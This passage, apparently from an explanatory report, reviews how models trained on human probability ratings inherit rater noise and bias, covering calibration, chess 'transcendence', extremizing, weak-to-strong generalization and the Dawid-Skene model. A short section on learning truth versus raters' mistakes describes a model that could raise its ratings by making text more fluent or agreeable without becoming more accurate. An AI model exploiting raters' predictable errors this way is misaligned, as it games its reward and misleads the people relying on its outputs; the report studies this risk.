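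In the experiment on the populations of American cities, the ratings of the 64 participants had an average correlation of 0.57. Averaging over 32 or 64 people brought the ratings close to perfect calibration, although the share on the right side of 0.5 rose only from 65% to 71%. Averaging pulled the ratings towards the middle, which happened to offset the participants' overconfidence. The Swedish students were already well calibrated, so the same pull made their calibration worse.

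Ariely and colleagues quote Ferrell (1994), who thought this shift towards underconfidence was a serious problem for anyone making decisions from the averages. They reply that better separation is worth having and that one can recalibrate the averages if necessary. This is convincing when outcomes are available. Without them, nobody can tell whether a set of averages resembles those of the Swedish students or those from the city experiment, and a correction that helps in the first case would make the averages worse in the second.

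### Predicting slow judgements

Evans and colleagues did train models on probability ratings. Besides the political claims, their dataset has 18,577 ratings by 619 people of *Fermi comparisons*, questions that call for a rough calculation. One example is whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. People could not look anything up. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60, and then had another 180 seconds for a slow answer.

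Each model predicted a person's slow rating of a question from other ratings by that person and by other people. Evans and colleagues tried several forms of *collaborative filtering*, which websites use to predict a customer's rating of a film from the ratings of similar customers. One version used matrix factorization, which describes each person and each question by a few numbers, and others used neural networks. They also tried a Bayesian linear regression that pooled all ratings of a question and ignored who gave them. They compared these models with two predictors that were given whether each claim was true. One predicted that everybody would give the right answer with full confidence, and the other predicted the average rating of true claims for each true claim and the average rating of false claims for each false one. The table shows the mean squared distance between the predictions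 and people's slow ratings.

| Predictor | Political claims | Fermi comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Right answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Average rating of true or false claims | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The best model improved on always predicting 0.5 by about 10% for political claims and 29% for Fermi comparisons. When the researchers removed almost all the slow ratings from the training data, leaving them for only 3% of person-question pairs, the model's error rose from 0.123 to 0.127 on political claims and from 0.098 to 0.114 on Fermi comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for collecting mostly quick ratings, but quick and slow ratings differed little in this dataset, which made the substitution easier.

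None of these numbers can show a model doing better than its raters, because the raters' own answers are the target. The predictor that gives the right answer with full confidence would have a Brier score of 0 against the outcomes, but it predicts people's ratings worse than a constant 0.5 does. Evans and colleagues had the fact-checkers' verdicts and could have scored both the models and the raters against them, which would have tested accuracy and calibration to outcomes. They compared the models only with ratings because they aimed to predict people's judgements.

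The data also limited what the models could learn. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from a claim's wording whether people would find it plausible, and the language models the researchers tried in 2018 overfitted. The most successful model ignored the wording and relied on other people's ratings of the same question, so it could not have predicted ratings for a claim that no one had rated yet. The models could not learn much about individual people either. The researchers ranked people by their accuracy on half of their answers to Fermi comparisons, then checked the ranking against the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. They recommend collecting more ratings per person, and perhaps millions of questions with mostly quick ratings.

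### Models that outplay their training data

Language model researchers took up the question of bootstrapping again under the name *transcendence*. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. They removed all games by players above a certain chess rating, which estimates playing strength, and then had each model play 300 games against a chess program. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at a level of roughly 1,500.

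They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned in training, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players cannot beat the best of them if each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The model's expected result is then the average of the players' results. At low temperature, it plays the move that the players jointly favour, like a majority vote.

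Lowering the temperature helps because weak players often make sensible moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Lowering it from 1 to nearly 0 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than those players. The researchers suggest that these players' errors were too similar, and they found less variety in the moves that stronger players made from common positions. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the study used only three datasets.

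The chess result measures the quality of decisions, which is a form of accuracy. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu and colleagues, extends the idea with experiments that also measure accuracy. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so that a language model could not already know the facts, and simulated experts who each knew some of them. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*, and it is the same effect as in chess.

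*Skill selection* can work even if most experts share a misconception, provided that experts write more often about what they know, as lawyers do about law. The training data then contain more correct statements than wrong ones on each topic, even though most experts are wrong about most topics. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, models came close to perfect accuracy although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The same mechanism could improve the average of probability ratings if people chose to rate claims they knew about. It cannot help when a researcher assigns claims to raters at random.

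In *skill generalization*, the model combines facts that no single expert knows together. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that place. A model trained on such facts separately answered 34% of the combined questions correctly, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The model did more than average out errors, since no rater could have given the right answer. But the simulated experts made no errors, so the experiment does not show what a model would do with noisy ratings of such questions.

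### Why the most likely answer is a poor probability

Low temperature improves chess play because only the chosen move counts. Suppose a model trained on yes-or-no answers gives "true" a probability of 0.7 for a certain kind of claim, and 70% of these claims are true. At temperature 1, it says "true" 70% of the time and is right on 58% of the claims. At temperature 0, it always says "true" and is right on 70%. But treating that answer as a probability estimate means replacing 0.7 with 1.0, which worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

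A model that predicts the ratings themselves loses the benefit of averaging if it reports the most likely rating instead of the mean. In the first example of the previous section, claims that were true with probability 0.7 received ratings of 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. Such a model will answer with whichever rating is slightly more common in the training data, and its expected Brier score will be 0.25, the same as the raters'. To keep the benefit, it has to report the mean of the ratings it predicts, which is 0.7.

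Temperatures between 0 and 1 also distort a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the temperature divides the log-odds, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.7 into 0.84, just as doubling the weights of a linear formula does. This is a form of extremizing, which would have improved the Swedish students' averages but worsened those of the participants in the city experiment. Zhang and colleagues could find the best temperature because every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but someone who has only ratings has no such result to check against.

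## Rater errors that training preserves

### What ratings cannot show

Suppose raters give a certain kind of claim an average rating of 0.7. If the raters are unbiased, 70% of these claims are true. If they rate every claim 0.1 too high, only 60% are true. The ratings are identical in both cases, so a model trained on them learns 0.7 regardless, and collecting more ratings or using a better model won't reveal the bias.

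Comparing raters doesn't show who is closer to the truth either. If Ann averages 0.8 on these claims and Bob averages 0.7, their ratings show only that they differ by 0.1. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) states the problem generally for a model that learns from several imperfect sources. Adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every source's error leaves all the labels unchanged. The paper also constructs two worlds in which each of two sources supplies the same labels, but the best training mixture weights the sources 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. The labels alone therefore don't show which source deserves more weight.

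Only an additional assumption can separate such cases. Several can help, but each can be wrong.

| Assumption | What it reveals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with known outcomes have the same bias as the rest | The bias, from comparing ratings with outcomes | The known outcomes belong to easier claims |
| Somebody knows the overall share of true claims | The average bias over all claims | The bias varies from claim to claim |
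| Raters err independently of one another | Each rater's accuracy, from patterns of agreement | Raters share a misconception |
| Raters turn beliefs into numbers by a known rule | The beliefs behind the ratings | The beliefs are wrong |
| Errors cancel on a particular scale | Which kind of average to use | The scatter reflects knowledge, or cancels on another scale |

Known outcomes are the most direct remedy. Li and Cai call them anchors, and find that the number needed to choose among sources depends on how much the labels leave undetermined, not on the complexity of the model. A uniform bias is a single unknown number, so a modest sample is enough. If 60% of the claims are true, checking 100 of them estimates that share with a standard error of about 0.05, just enough to notice that an average rating of 0.7 is too high. If each of 20 topics might have its own bias, the same precision for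 each topic takes 2,000 outcomes.

### Noise on the log-odds scale

Averaging ratings can itself create a bias. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1), and each rater is equally likely to triple the odds or divide them by three. The ratings are then 0.964 (27 to 1) or 0.75 (3 to 1). These errors cancel on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale, where the mean is 0.857. A model fitted with the Brier score or cross-entropy learns 0.857 and is underconfident. Measured in log-odds, the bias shrinks as the true probability approaches 0.5. For a true probability of 0.7 the mean is 0.656, and for 0.5 it is 0.5.

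Averaging the log-odds instead gives back 0.9. A model can learn this average by predicting log-odds and minimizing squared error on that scale. However, ratings of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so somebody has to choose a cap, which affects the average. A rating of 1 counts as log-odds of 4.6 if the cap is 0.99 and 9.2 if it is 0.9999.

Averaging log-odds can also be wrong. The same ratings of 0.964 and 0.75 could come from calibrated raters who know different things about claims that look alike to the model. In that case 85.7% of the claims are true, so the plain average is correct and the log-odds average is overconfident.

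### Ratings pulled towards the middle

People tend to avoid ratings near 0 and 1, which psychologists call *conservatism*. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain it as a reasonable response to limited evidence. In their model, a person judges a probability by remembering or imagining cases. Somebody at a village fair who wonders whether her throw will knock a coconut off its stick might recall N earlier throws, of which S succeeded. Reporting S/N would mean claiming certainty after a single successful throw. Instead, she behaves as if she had also seen β extra successes and β extra failures, and reports

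$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With one successful throw and β = 1, she says 2/3. If each case she recalls or imagines is a success with probability P, her average rating is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,P+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This caution can make each person's ratings more accurate but make a model trained on many people's ratings less accurate. For example, when P = 0.7, N = 8 and β = 1, people who report S/N have a mean squared error of 0.026, all of it from noise. People who add the extra cases have an error of 0.018, but their ratings average 0.66. Training averages out the noise in both sets of ratings, so a model would learn 0.7 from the first group and 0.66 from the second.

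If d = β/(N + 2β), the average rating is (1 − 2d)P + d, so one can recover P by subtracting d and dividing by 1 − 2d. Average ratings don't determine β and N separately, but the correction requires only d. It also doesn't depend on having the right psychological theory, because a rival theory by Costello and Watts, in which people misremember each case with probability d, gives the same average for a simple event.

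Finding d is difficult. In the example it is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and got 0.27. With eight cases, that value would lower 0.7 only to 0.69.

A person's own ratings can provide some evidence about d. The probability that a throw hits the coconut should equal the probability that it hits and the coconut falls, plus the probability that it hits and the coconut stays. The pull adds d twice to the sum of the two parts and once to the whole, so the ratings of the parts should add up to d more than the rating of the whole, on average. Experiments by Costello and Watts found deviations from such identities in the direction that conservatism would produce. The excess overstates d if people imagine fewer cases when they judge combined events, as Zhu and colleagues allow. Comparing a claim with its denial would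 not work, because the two pulls cancel and the average ratings still add up to 1.

Even a correct value of d only recovers what the rater believed before she moderated her answer. That belief may be wrong because some cases come to mind more easily than others. For example, people wrongly think more English words begin with k than have k as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. If most raters make this mistake, a correction for conservatism will leave it in place or make it worse.

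### Training on exaggerated and cautious labels

To see what such distortions do to a trained classifier, one needs to know the true probabilities, which real datasets rarely contain. de Vries and Thierens therefore built their own test data from 17 real datasets. They trained a model on each and treated its predictions as the truth, then hid some of the input features so that the remaining ones left the answer uncertain. This gave them a correct soft label for each item. They distorted the probability p of the most likely class with the formula

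$$\hat p = p+\frac{b}{\epsilon}\sin(\epsilon\pi p)$$

Here b is the strength of the distortion, and its sign sets the direction. With ε = 1, the formula makes ratings too high (*overprediction*) or too low (*underprediction*). With ε = 2, it makes them too extreme or too moderate. The researchers also varied the strength at random from item to item. The table shows the formula's results at 0.3, the greatest average strength they used.

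| True probability | Overprediction | Underprediction | Too extreme | Too moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The experiments compared classifiers trained on these soft labels with classifiers trained only on the most likely class, measuring how well each ranked items and how far its probabilities were from the true ones. The strongest soft-label methods averaged many classifiers. They ranked items less accurately as each distortion grew, but still better than comparable methods trained on single classes. Their probabilities were also closer to the true ones when the hidden features left a lot of uncertainty. When little uncertainty remained, neither approach had a clear advantage.

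Oddly, when uncertainty was low, a small amount of overprediction or extremity in the labels brought the soft-label classifiers' probabilities closer to the truth. Perhaps the classifiers were too cautious to begin with and the exaggerated labels offset this, much as averaging offset people's overconfidence about city populations.

De Vries and Thierens also tested what they call random noise, but the name is misleading for soft labels. With two classes, this noise replaces p with (1 − 2d)p + d on average, which is the same pull towards 0.5 as in the Bayesian sampler. A moderate pull leaves the most likely class unchanged, so methods that use only that class should suffer less. Consistent with this, when there was little uncertainty and a lot of this noise, the methods trained on single classes gave probabilities closer to the truth than the soft-label ensembles did.

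The ranking results are weak evidence about calibration because each distortion in the table preserves the order of the probabilities. A classifier could learn to rank every item correctly while getting every probability wrong. In the test on real data, medical experts had judged whether patients had urinary tract infections and stated their confidence, and classifiers trained on soft labels predicted that confidence more accurately. Nobody had a better record of who was infected, so the test could only measure calibration to the raters.

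### Errors tied to content

A single correction curve, if known, can undo rater errors that depend only on a claim's probability, but not errors that depend on its content. Suppose raters score fluent claims 0.1 too high and clumsy ones 0.1 too low, and fluency is unrelated to truth. Claims that are true 70% of the time then get an average score of 0.8 if they are fluent and 0.6 if they are clumsy.

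A model that uses only the topic averages the ratings of fluent and clumsy claims and learns the correct probability, 0.7. A more capable model that also detects fluency learns 0.8 for fluent claims and 0.6 for clumsy ones, so its Brier score is worse by 0.01. No recalibration curve can fix this, because a prediction of 0.8 might belong to a fluent claim that should get 0.7 or a clumsy one that should get 0.9. Such errors do more damage when another model is trained to get high ratings, because that model can make its text more fluent or agreeable without making it more accurate.

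Li and Cai analyse this effect for linear models. The trained model reproduces the part of the raters' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the sources have an average squared error of 5 in each of two scenarios, but the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest error follows a pattern the model can represent. Choosing the most accurate raters therefore does not always produce the most accurate model.

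### Extremizing and shared information

Extremizing deals with a different error, the underconfidence that appears when one averages people who each know something different. A common method averages the raters' log-odds, multiplies the result by a factor α, and converts it back to a probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p^*)=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{logit}(p_i)$$

Here logit(p) means the log-odds of p, n is the number of raters, and any α above 1 moves the result away from 0.5.

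The right value of α depends on how much information the raters share. Suppose half of all claims are true and five calibrated raters each give a claim 0.7. If all five read the same newspaper article, they have one piece of evidence between them, so the combined estimate should stay at 0.7 and α should be 1. If each has an independent clue, their odds multiply to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the estimate should be 0.986 and α should be 5. The five ratings are the same in both cases, so α can't be determined from them alone.

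Research on forecasting has found the same dependence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that a forecast that used everybody's information would tend to be more extreme than a common kind of average. But according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), averages from teams of superforecasters, who know a lot and share it with each other, often need little or no extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) points out that shared information can even be a reason to make the average less extreme.

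The formula also assumes a starting probability of 0.5, which is wrong when true claims are rare. Suppose 20% of claims are true and two raters with independent clues both say 0.4. Each clue has raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, so together they should raise it further, to 0.64. Extremizing with α = 2 lowers the 0.4 estimate to 0.31.

People without outcomes for their own claims can use the α that gives the best Brier score on other questions that have resolved. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) applied a value of 2, recommended by earlier work on geopolitical forecasts, to 14 datasets of human forecasts. The method did well on some datasets, but neither it nor the other existing methods they tried did well consistently. This would be expected if forecasters shared more information in some datasets than in others. According to *Combining and Extremizing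 Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), both the amount and the direction of the adjustment depend on data with known outcomes.

A borrowed α therefore works only if the new raters resemble the old ones in what they share and how much they exaggerate, and if the new questions have a similar base rate. An α estimated from questions that resolve quickly, such as who will win an election, may not work for questions that might never resolve. Even the Swedish students and the participants in the city experiment needed different corrections, although both groups answered factual questions about geography.

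A fitted model may not need extremizing. If the model has no more information than each rater, the average of calibrated ratings is the right answer. Extremizing becomes useful when the model has information that individual raters lacked, for example because it learned from many ratings of the same claim.

### The dispute over whether models learn truth or raters' mistakes

Language models learn a lot from text before training on ratings, so a model may already represent whether a claim is true, separately from whether people would believe it. Training on ratings could draw out this knowledge, or it could teach the model to predict what raters say, including their mistakes.

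Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the second outcome. He argues that human raters' errors follow predictable patterns with short descriptions, so the best predictor of the ratings also predicts the errors. This is correct about the training objective, since a model that minimizes the Brier score against ratings should learn their conditional mean, including their bias. Yudkowsky also thinks that a powerful system trained to maximize such ratings would be lethal, but that claim needs further argument because it concerns what a policy does with the errors.

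Neural networks can tolerate very noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks learned to recognize handwritten digits even with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. They did almost as well when the noise favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a related result for noise that makes every wrong label equally likely, but leaves open the case where the noise depends on the class or the individual item.

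This reply does not hold for the most important case, a false claim that most raters believe. The wrong answer is then the most common label, so the condition for robustness is not met. The results are also about accuracy rather than calibration. If the 20 noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, only about 14% of an image's labels are correct, and each wrong digit has about 10%. A network that learns these shares perfectly will always pick the right digit but give it a probability of only 0.14.

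A better reply comes from experiments on language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used its predictions to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the student closed between the small model and a large model trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

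On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2 typically recovered about half the accuracy gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss that rewarded confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But that loss pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1, and higher accuracy is not evidence that the resulting probabilities are calibrated. Results were much worse when the models predicted which ChatGPT responses people preferred. That task used human preferences as the correct answers, so it measured how well the models recovered raters' opinions.

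The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but Burns and colleagues could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting other models' errors, at least with limited data.

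In their most relevant experiment, reported in an appendix, they trained simple classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was far more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the added noise but kept the systematic errors.

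Later theory helps to explain this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected gain to the distance between its predictions and the teacher's, and finds a gain more likely when the student approximates a kind of average of its teacher. The earlier ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 illustrate this for the Brier score. The model's answer of 0.7 is at a mean squared distance of 0.04 from them, and it improves on their average Brier score by exactly 0.04, whether 70% or 60% of the claims are true. If 60% are true, bias still adds 0.01 to the model's Brier score, but the size of the gain doesn't reveal this.

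Early stopping can help because a model may learn correct patterns before it fits the exceptions. In an analysis of small image networks, Oh, Song and Yun (*From Linear to Nonlinear*, 2025) found that, with plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could undo the benefit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, greater capacity and stronger regularization (penalizing complicated solutions) among the usual explanations of why students outperform their teachers. Someone without outcomes has no reliable way to choose when to stop.

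Other work has found limits that more labels do not remove. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that in its framework, training on biased labels does not converge to the correct answer. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study students trained on labels from teachers that rely partly on misleading cues, such as a pasture behind a cow. With enough labels, the student always improved on the teacher if unusual cases, such as cows in a desert, were equally common in both models' training data. If they were not, the student could fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped, but selecting examples by confidence is risky when raters are confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to select the trustworthy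 labels, starts from earlier theoretical work by others, which found that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

For models trained on human ratings, the evidence favours Yudkowsky's view of easily predicted errors. The experiments with small supervisors probably understate the problem. Burns and colleagues note that their large models had not learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Pretraining on human writing already trains language models extensively to predict common misconceptions.

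Following the advice to collect more ratings reduces noise, but it also makes the model more likely to learn the raters' shared errors. Suppose raters score 2% of claims 0.3 too high, in a way the model could learn to predict. Ignoring this bias adds 1.8 to the model's total squared error on a set of 1,000 ratings, and 1,800 on a set of a million. Any tendency towards the truth that the model has from pretraining stays the same, so a larger set of ratings is more likely to overcome it.

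Another option is to train on a smaller set of claims that people have checked carefully. That removes the errors from the labels, but the checked claims will usually be the easy ones, so the model has to generalize to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

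## Estimating each rater's noise and bias

So far, every rating has counted equally. When several people rate the same claims, their pattern of agreement can show who is more accurate, even though nobody knows the answers. A model can then give the better raters more weight and correct for the others' biases. This works only if the raters err independently of one another.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

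Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each vote yes or no on many claims. Each has a fixed chance of being right, the same for true and false claims, and their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If raters i and j have accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, and A is the share of claims on which they agree, then

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74% of claims, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Bob and Cal on 56%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for Ann, so her accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for Bob and 0.6 for Cal.

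The agreement rate between two raters is not enough to determine each rater's accuracy. If Ann and Bob agree on 74% of claims, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, or both could be about 0.85.

Even with three raters there is a second solution, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. In that solution Ann is right 10% of the time, Bob 20% and Cal 40%, and every claim has the opposite truth value. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so collecting more votes can't rule out the second one. To choose between them, we have to assume that raters are right more often than wrong, which is reasonable for most general-knowledge claims but not for a set of trick questions.

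The raters also need enough claims in common. The standard error of an agreement rate can reach 0.05 with 100 shared claims and 0.22 with five. In Evans and colleagues' data, the median rater judged only five statements, so most pairs of raters had too few in common to compare. If two groups of raters share no claims, nobody can tell whether one group's answers are reversed relative to the other's, or which group is more accurate.

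### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) turned this idea into a general method for medical records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data. Five anaesthetists read standard forms on 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

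In the model for yes-or-no votes, each claim has a hidden truth value, and a share p of all claims are true. Each rater j has a *noise channel*, which consists of the probability αⱼ that she says yes to a true claim and the probability βⱼ that she says no to a false one. Using two numbers allows for bias as well as noise, because a rater inclined to say yes has a high α and a low β. Gao and Zhou (2013) study a simplified form with one accuracy number per rater, as in the example above. In both forms, the raters' votes are independent once the truth is fixed.

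If we knew which claims were true, we could find α and β by counting. If we knew α and β, we could work out how likely each claim is to be true. *Expectation maximization* (EM) alternates between these two calculations. It needs a first guess at the probability μᵢ that claim i is true, and the usual choice is the share of raters who said yes. Writing yᵢⱼ for rater j's vote on claim i, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, one step estimates the noise channels:

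$$\alpha_j=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}\qquad \beta_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}$$

The average of μ over all claims also gives a new estimate of p. The other step updates each μ with Bayes' theorem, where Tᵢ is the probability of the votes on claim i if it is true and Fᵢ is their probability if it is false:

$$\mu_i=\frac{p\,T_i}{p\,T_i+(1-p)\,F_i}$$

The table shows one round for three raters and six claims.

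| Claim | Ann | Bob | Cal | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 6 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The first guesses add up to 3, so p is 0.5. Ann said yes to claims 1, 2 and 3, whose guesses add up to 2.33, so her α is 2.33/3, or 0.78. Bob said yes to claims 1, 2 and 4, whose guesses add up to 2, so his α is 0.67. Cal's is also 0.67, and each rater's β equals their α. For claim 2, the votes have probability 0.78 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.173 if the claim is true and 0.22 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.049 if it is false. The new estimate is 0.173/(0.173 + 0.049), or 0.78, which is the same as Ann's α because Bob's and Cal's votes cancel.

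Ann gains influence because she is in the majority every time. Suppose she says yes to a new claim and the other two raters say no. The share of yes votes is 0.33, but the noise channels from the first round give the claim a probability of 0.47. A second round raises it to 0.60, so Ann's vote now outweighs the other two combined.

With further rounds, Ann's estimated accuracy approaches 1, which six claims are too few to justify. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own results. By default, their software in effect adds imaginary votes to each rater's record, roughly eight on true claims and eight on false ones, with 60% of them correct. Adding these votes lowers Ann's first estimate from 0.78 to 0.65. They also steer the model away from the reversed solution, because they build in the assumption that raters do better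 than chance.

The abstract of Dawid and Skene's paper describes EM as "slow but sure". Dempster, Laird and Rubin had already shown, in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, that no iteration makes the observed data less probable under the model. However, EM can converge to a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Yuchen Zhang, Xi Chen and colleagues point out in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that this makes EM's performance hard to guarantee, and propose a two-stage algorithm that gives it a better starting point than the majority vote.

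### Training a classifier at the same time

The Dawid-Skene model only estimates the truth of claims that somebody has rated. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) extends it to new items by replacing the overall share p with a classifier's prediction pᵢ for each item, based on the item's features. In every round, the algorithm retrains the classifier with the current μᵢ as soft labels, then uses the new predictions to help update μᵢ. If the features suggest that a lesion is malignant, for example, a radiologist who calls it malignant gets a slightly higher estimated accuracy, even if nobody else has looked at it.

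In their formula, rater j's vote has a weight equal to the log-odds of αⱼ plus the log-odds of βⱼ. Changing the vote from no to yes adds this weight to the log-odds of μᵢ. Someone who says yes 90% of the time regardless of the truth has an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.1, so her weight is zero and her votes have no effect. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight and is as informative as someone who is usually right.

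Raykar and colleagues tested the method on mammograms and breast MRI scans for which biopsies had established the truth. For the mammograms, they simulated the radiologists, some as experts and others as novices who did little better than chance. For the MRI scans, they used the judgements of four real radiologists. The table shows the probability that a classifier gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one.

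| Images and raters | Trained on biopsies | Trained jointly with rater model | Trained on majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2 experts and 3 novices | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Mammograms, 1 expert and 7 novices | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Breast MRI, 4 real radiologists | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

On the mammograms, joint training did almost as well as training on the biopsy results, but the test was favourable. The simulated radiologists followed the rater model exactly, including its assumption of independent errors, and the first row measures performance on the training images. The MRI result is more convincing because the radiologists were real and the researchers tested each lesion with a classifier that had not been trained on it, though there were only 75 lesions.

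Training the classifier jointly also beat estimating the truth first and then fitting a classifier to it, by 0.905 to 0.884 in one comparison on the mammograms. This is probably because the features add information about the truth that the votes lack.

All of these figures measure ranking, not calibration. Joint training can also reinforce an error that raters share if the classifier can predict that error from the claim's features. For example, if most raters trust fluent claims too much, the classifier learns to predict "true" for fluent claims, and in the next round the algorithm lowers its reliability estimates for raters who did not make that error.

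### Raters who give probabilities

A probability rating contains more information than a vote, but people differ in how they turn a belief into a number. Raykar and colleagues have a version for measurements, such as a polyp's diameter, which gives more weight to raters with less scatter. It assumes that nobody's measurements are too high or too low on average, which is a poor assumption for probabilities. A more realistic model works on the log-odds scale. If θᵢ is the log-odds of claim i and rᵢⱼ is rater j's rating of it, then

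$$\operatorname{logit}(r_{ij})=c_j+b_j\,\theta_i+e_{ij}$$

The slope bⱼ is below 1 for a cautious rater and above 1 for one who exaggerates. The shift cⱼ is positive for a rater who tends to rate claims as too probable. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is random noise with a standard deviation sⱼ, the rater's scatter. For a claim with a probability of 0.8, a rater with a slope of 0.5 and no shift typically says 0.67, and one with a slope of 1 and a shift of 0.5 typically says 0.87.

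Once we have estimated these habits, we can undo them by subtracting the shift from a rating's log-odds and dividing the result by the slope. Dividing by a slope of 0.5 also doubles the noise, so a rater with that slope should get a quarter of the weight of one with the same scatter and a slope of 1. As with votes, a fitting procedure estimates the raters' habits and the claims' log-odds together.

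The ratings determine only the ratios between the raters' slopes. Suppose Ann typically rates a claim 0.8 and Bob rates it 0.67, and Ann's log-odds are twice Bob's on every other claim too. They would give these ratings if Ann's slope were 1, Bob's were 0.5, and the claim's probability were 0.8. They would also give them if Ann's slope were 2, Bob's were 1, and the probability were 0.67. The shifts have the same problem, like the uniform bias in the previous section. Overlapping ratings can therefore be used to make raters consistent with each other, but calibration to outcomes still depends on an assumption about the typical rater.

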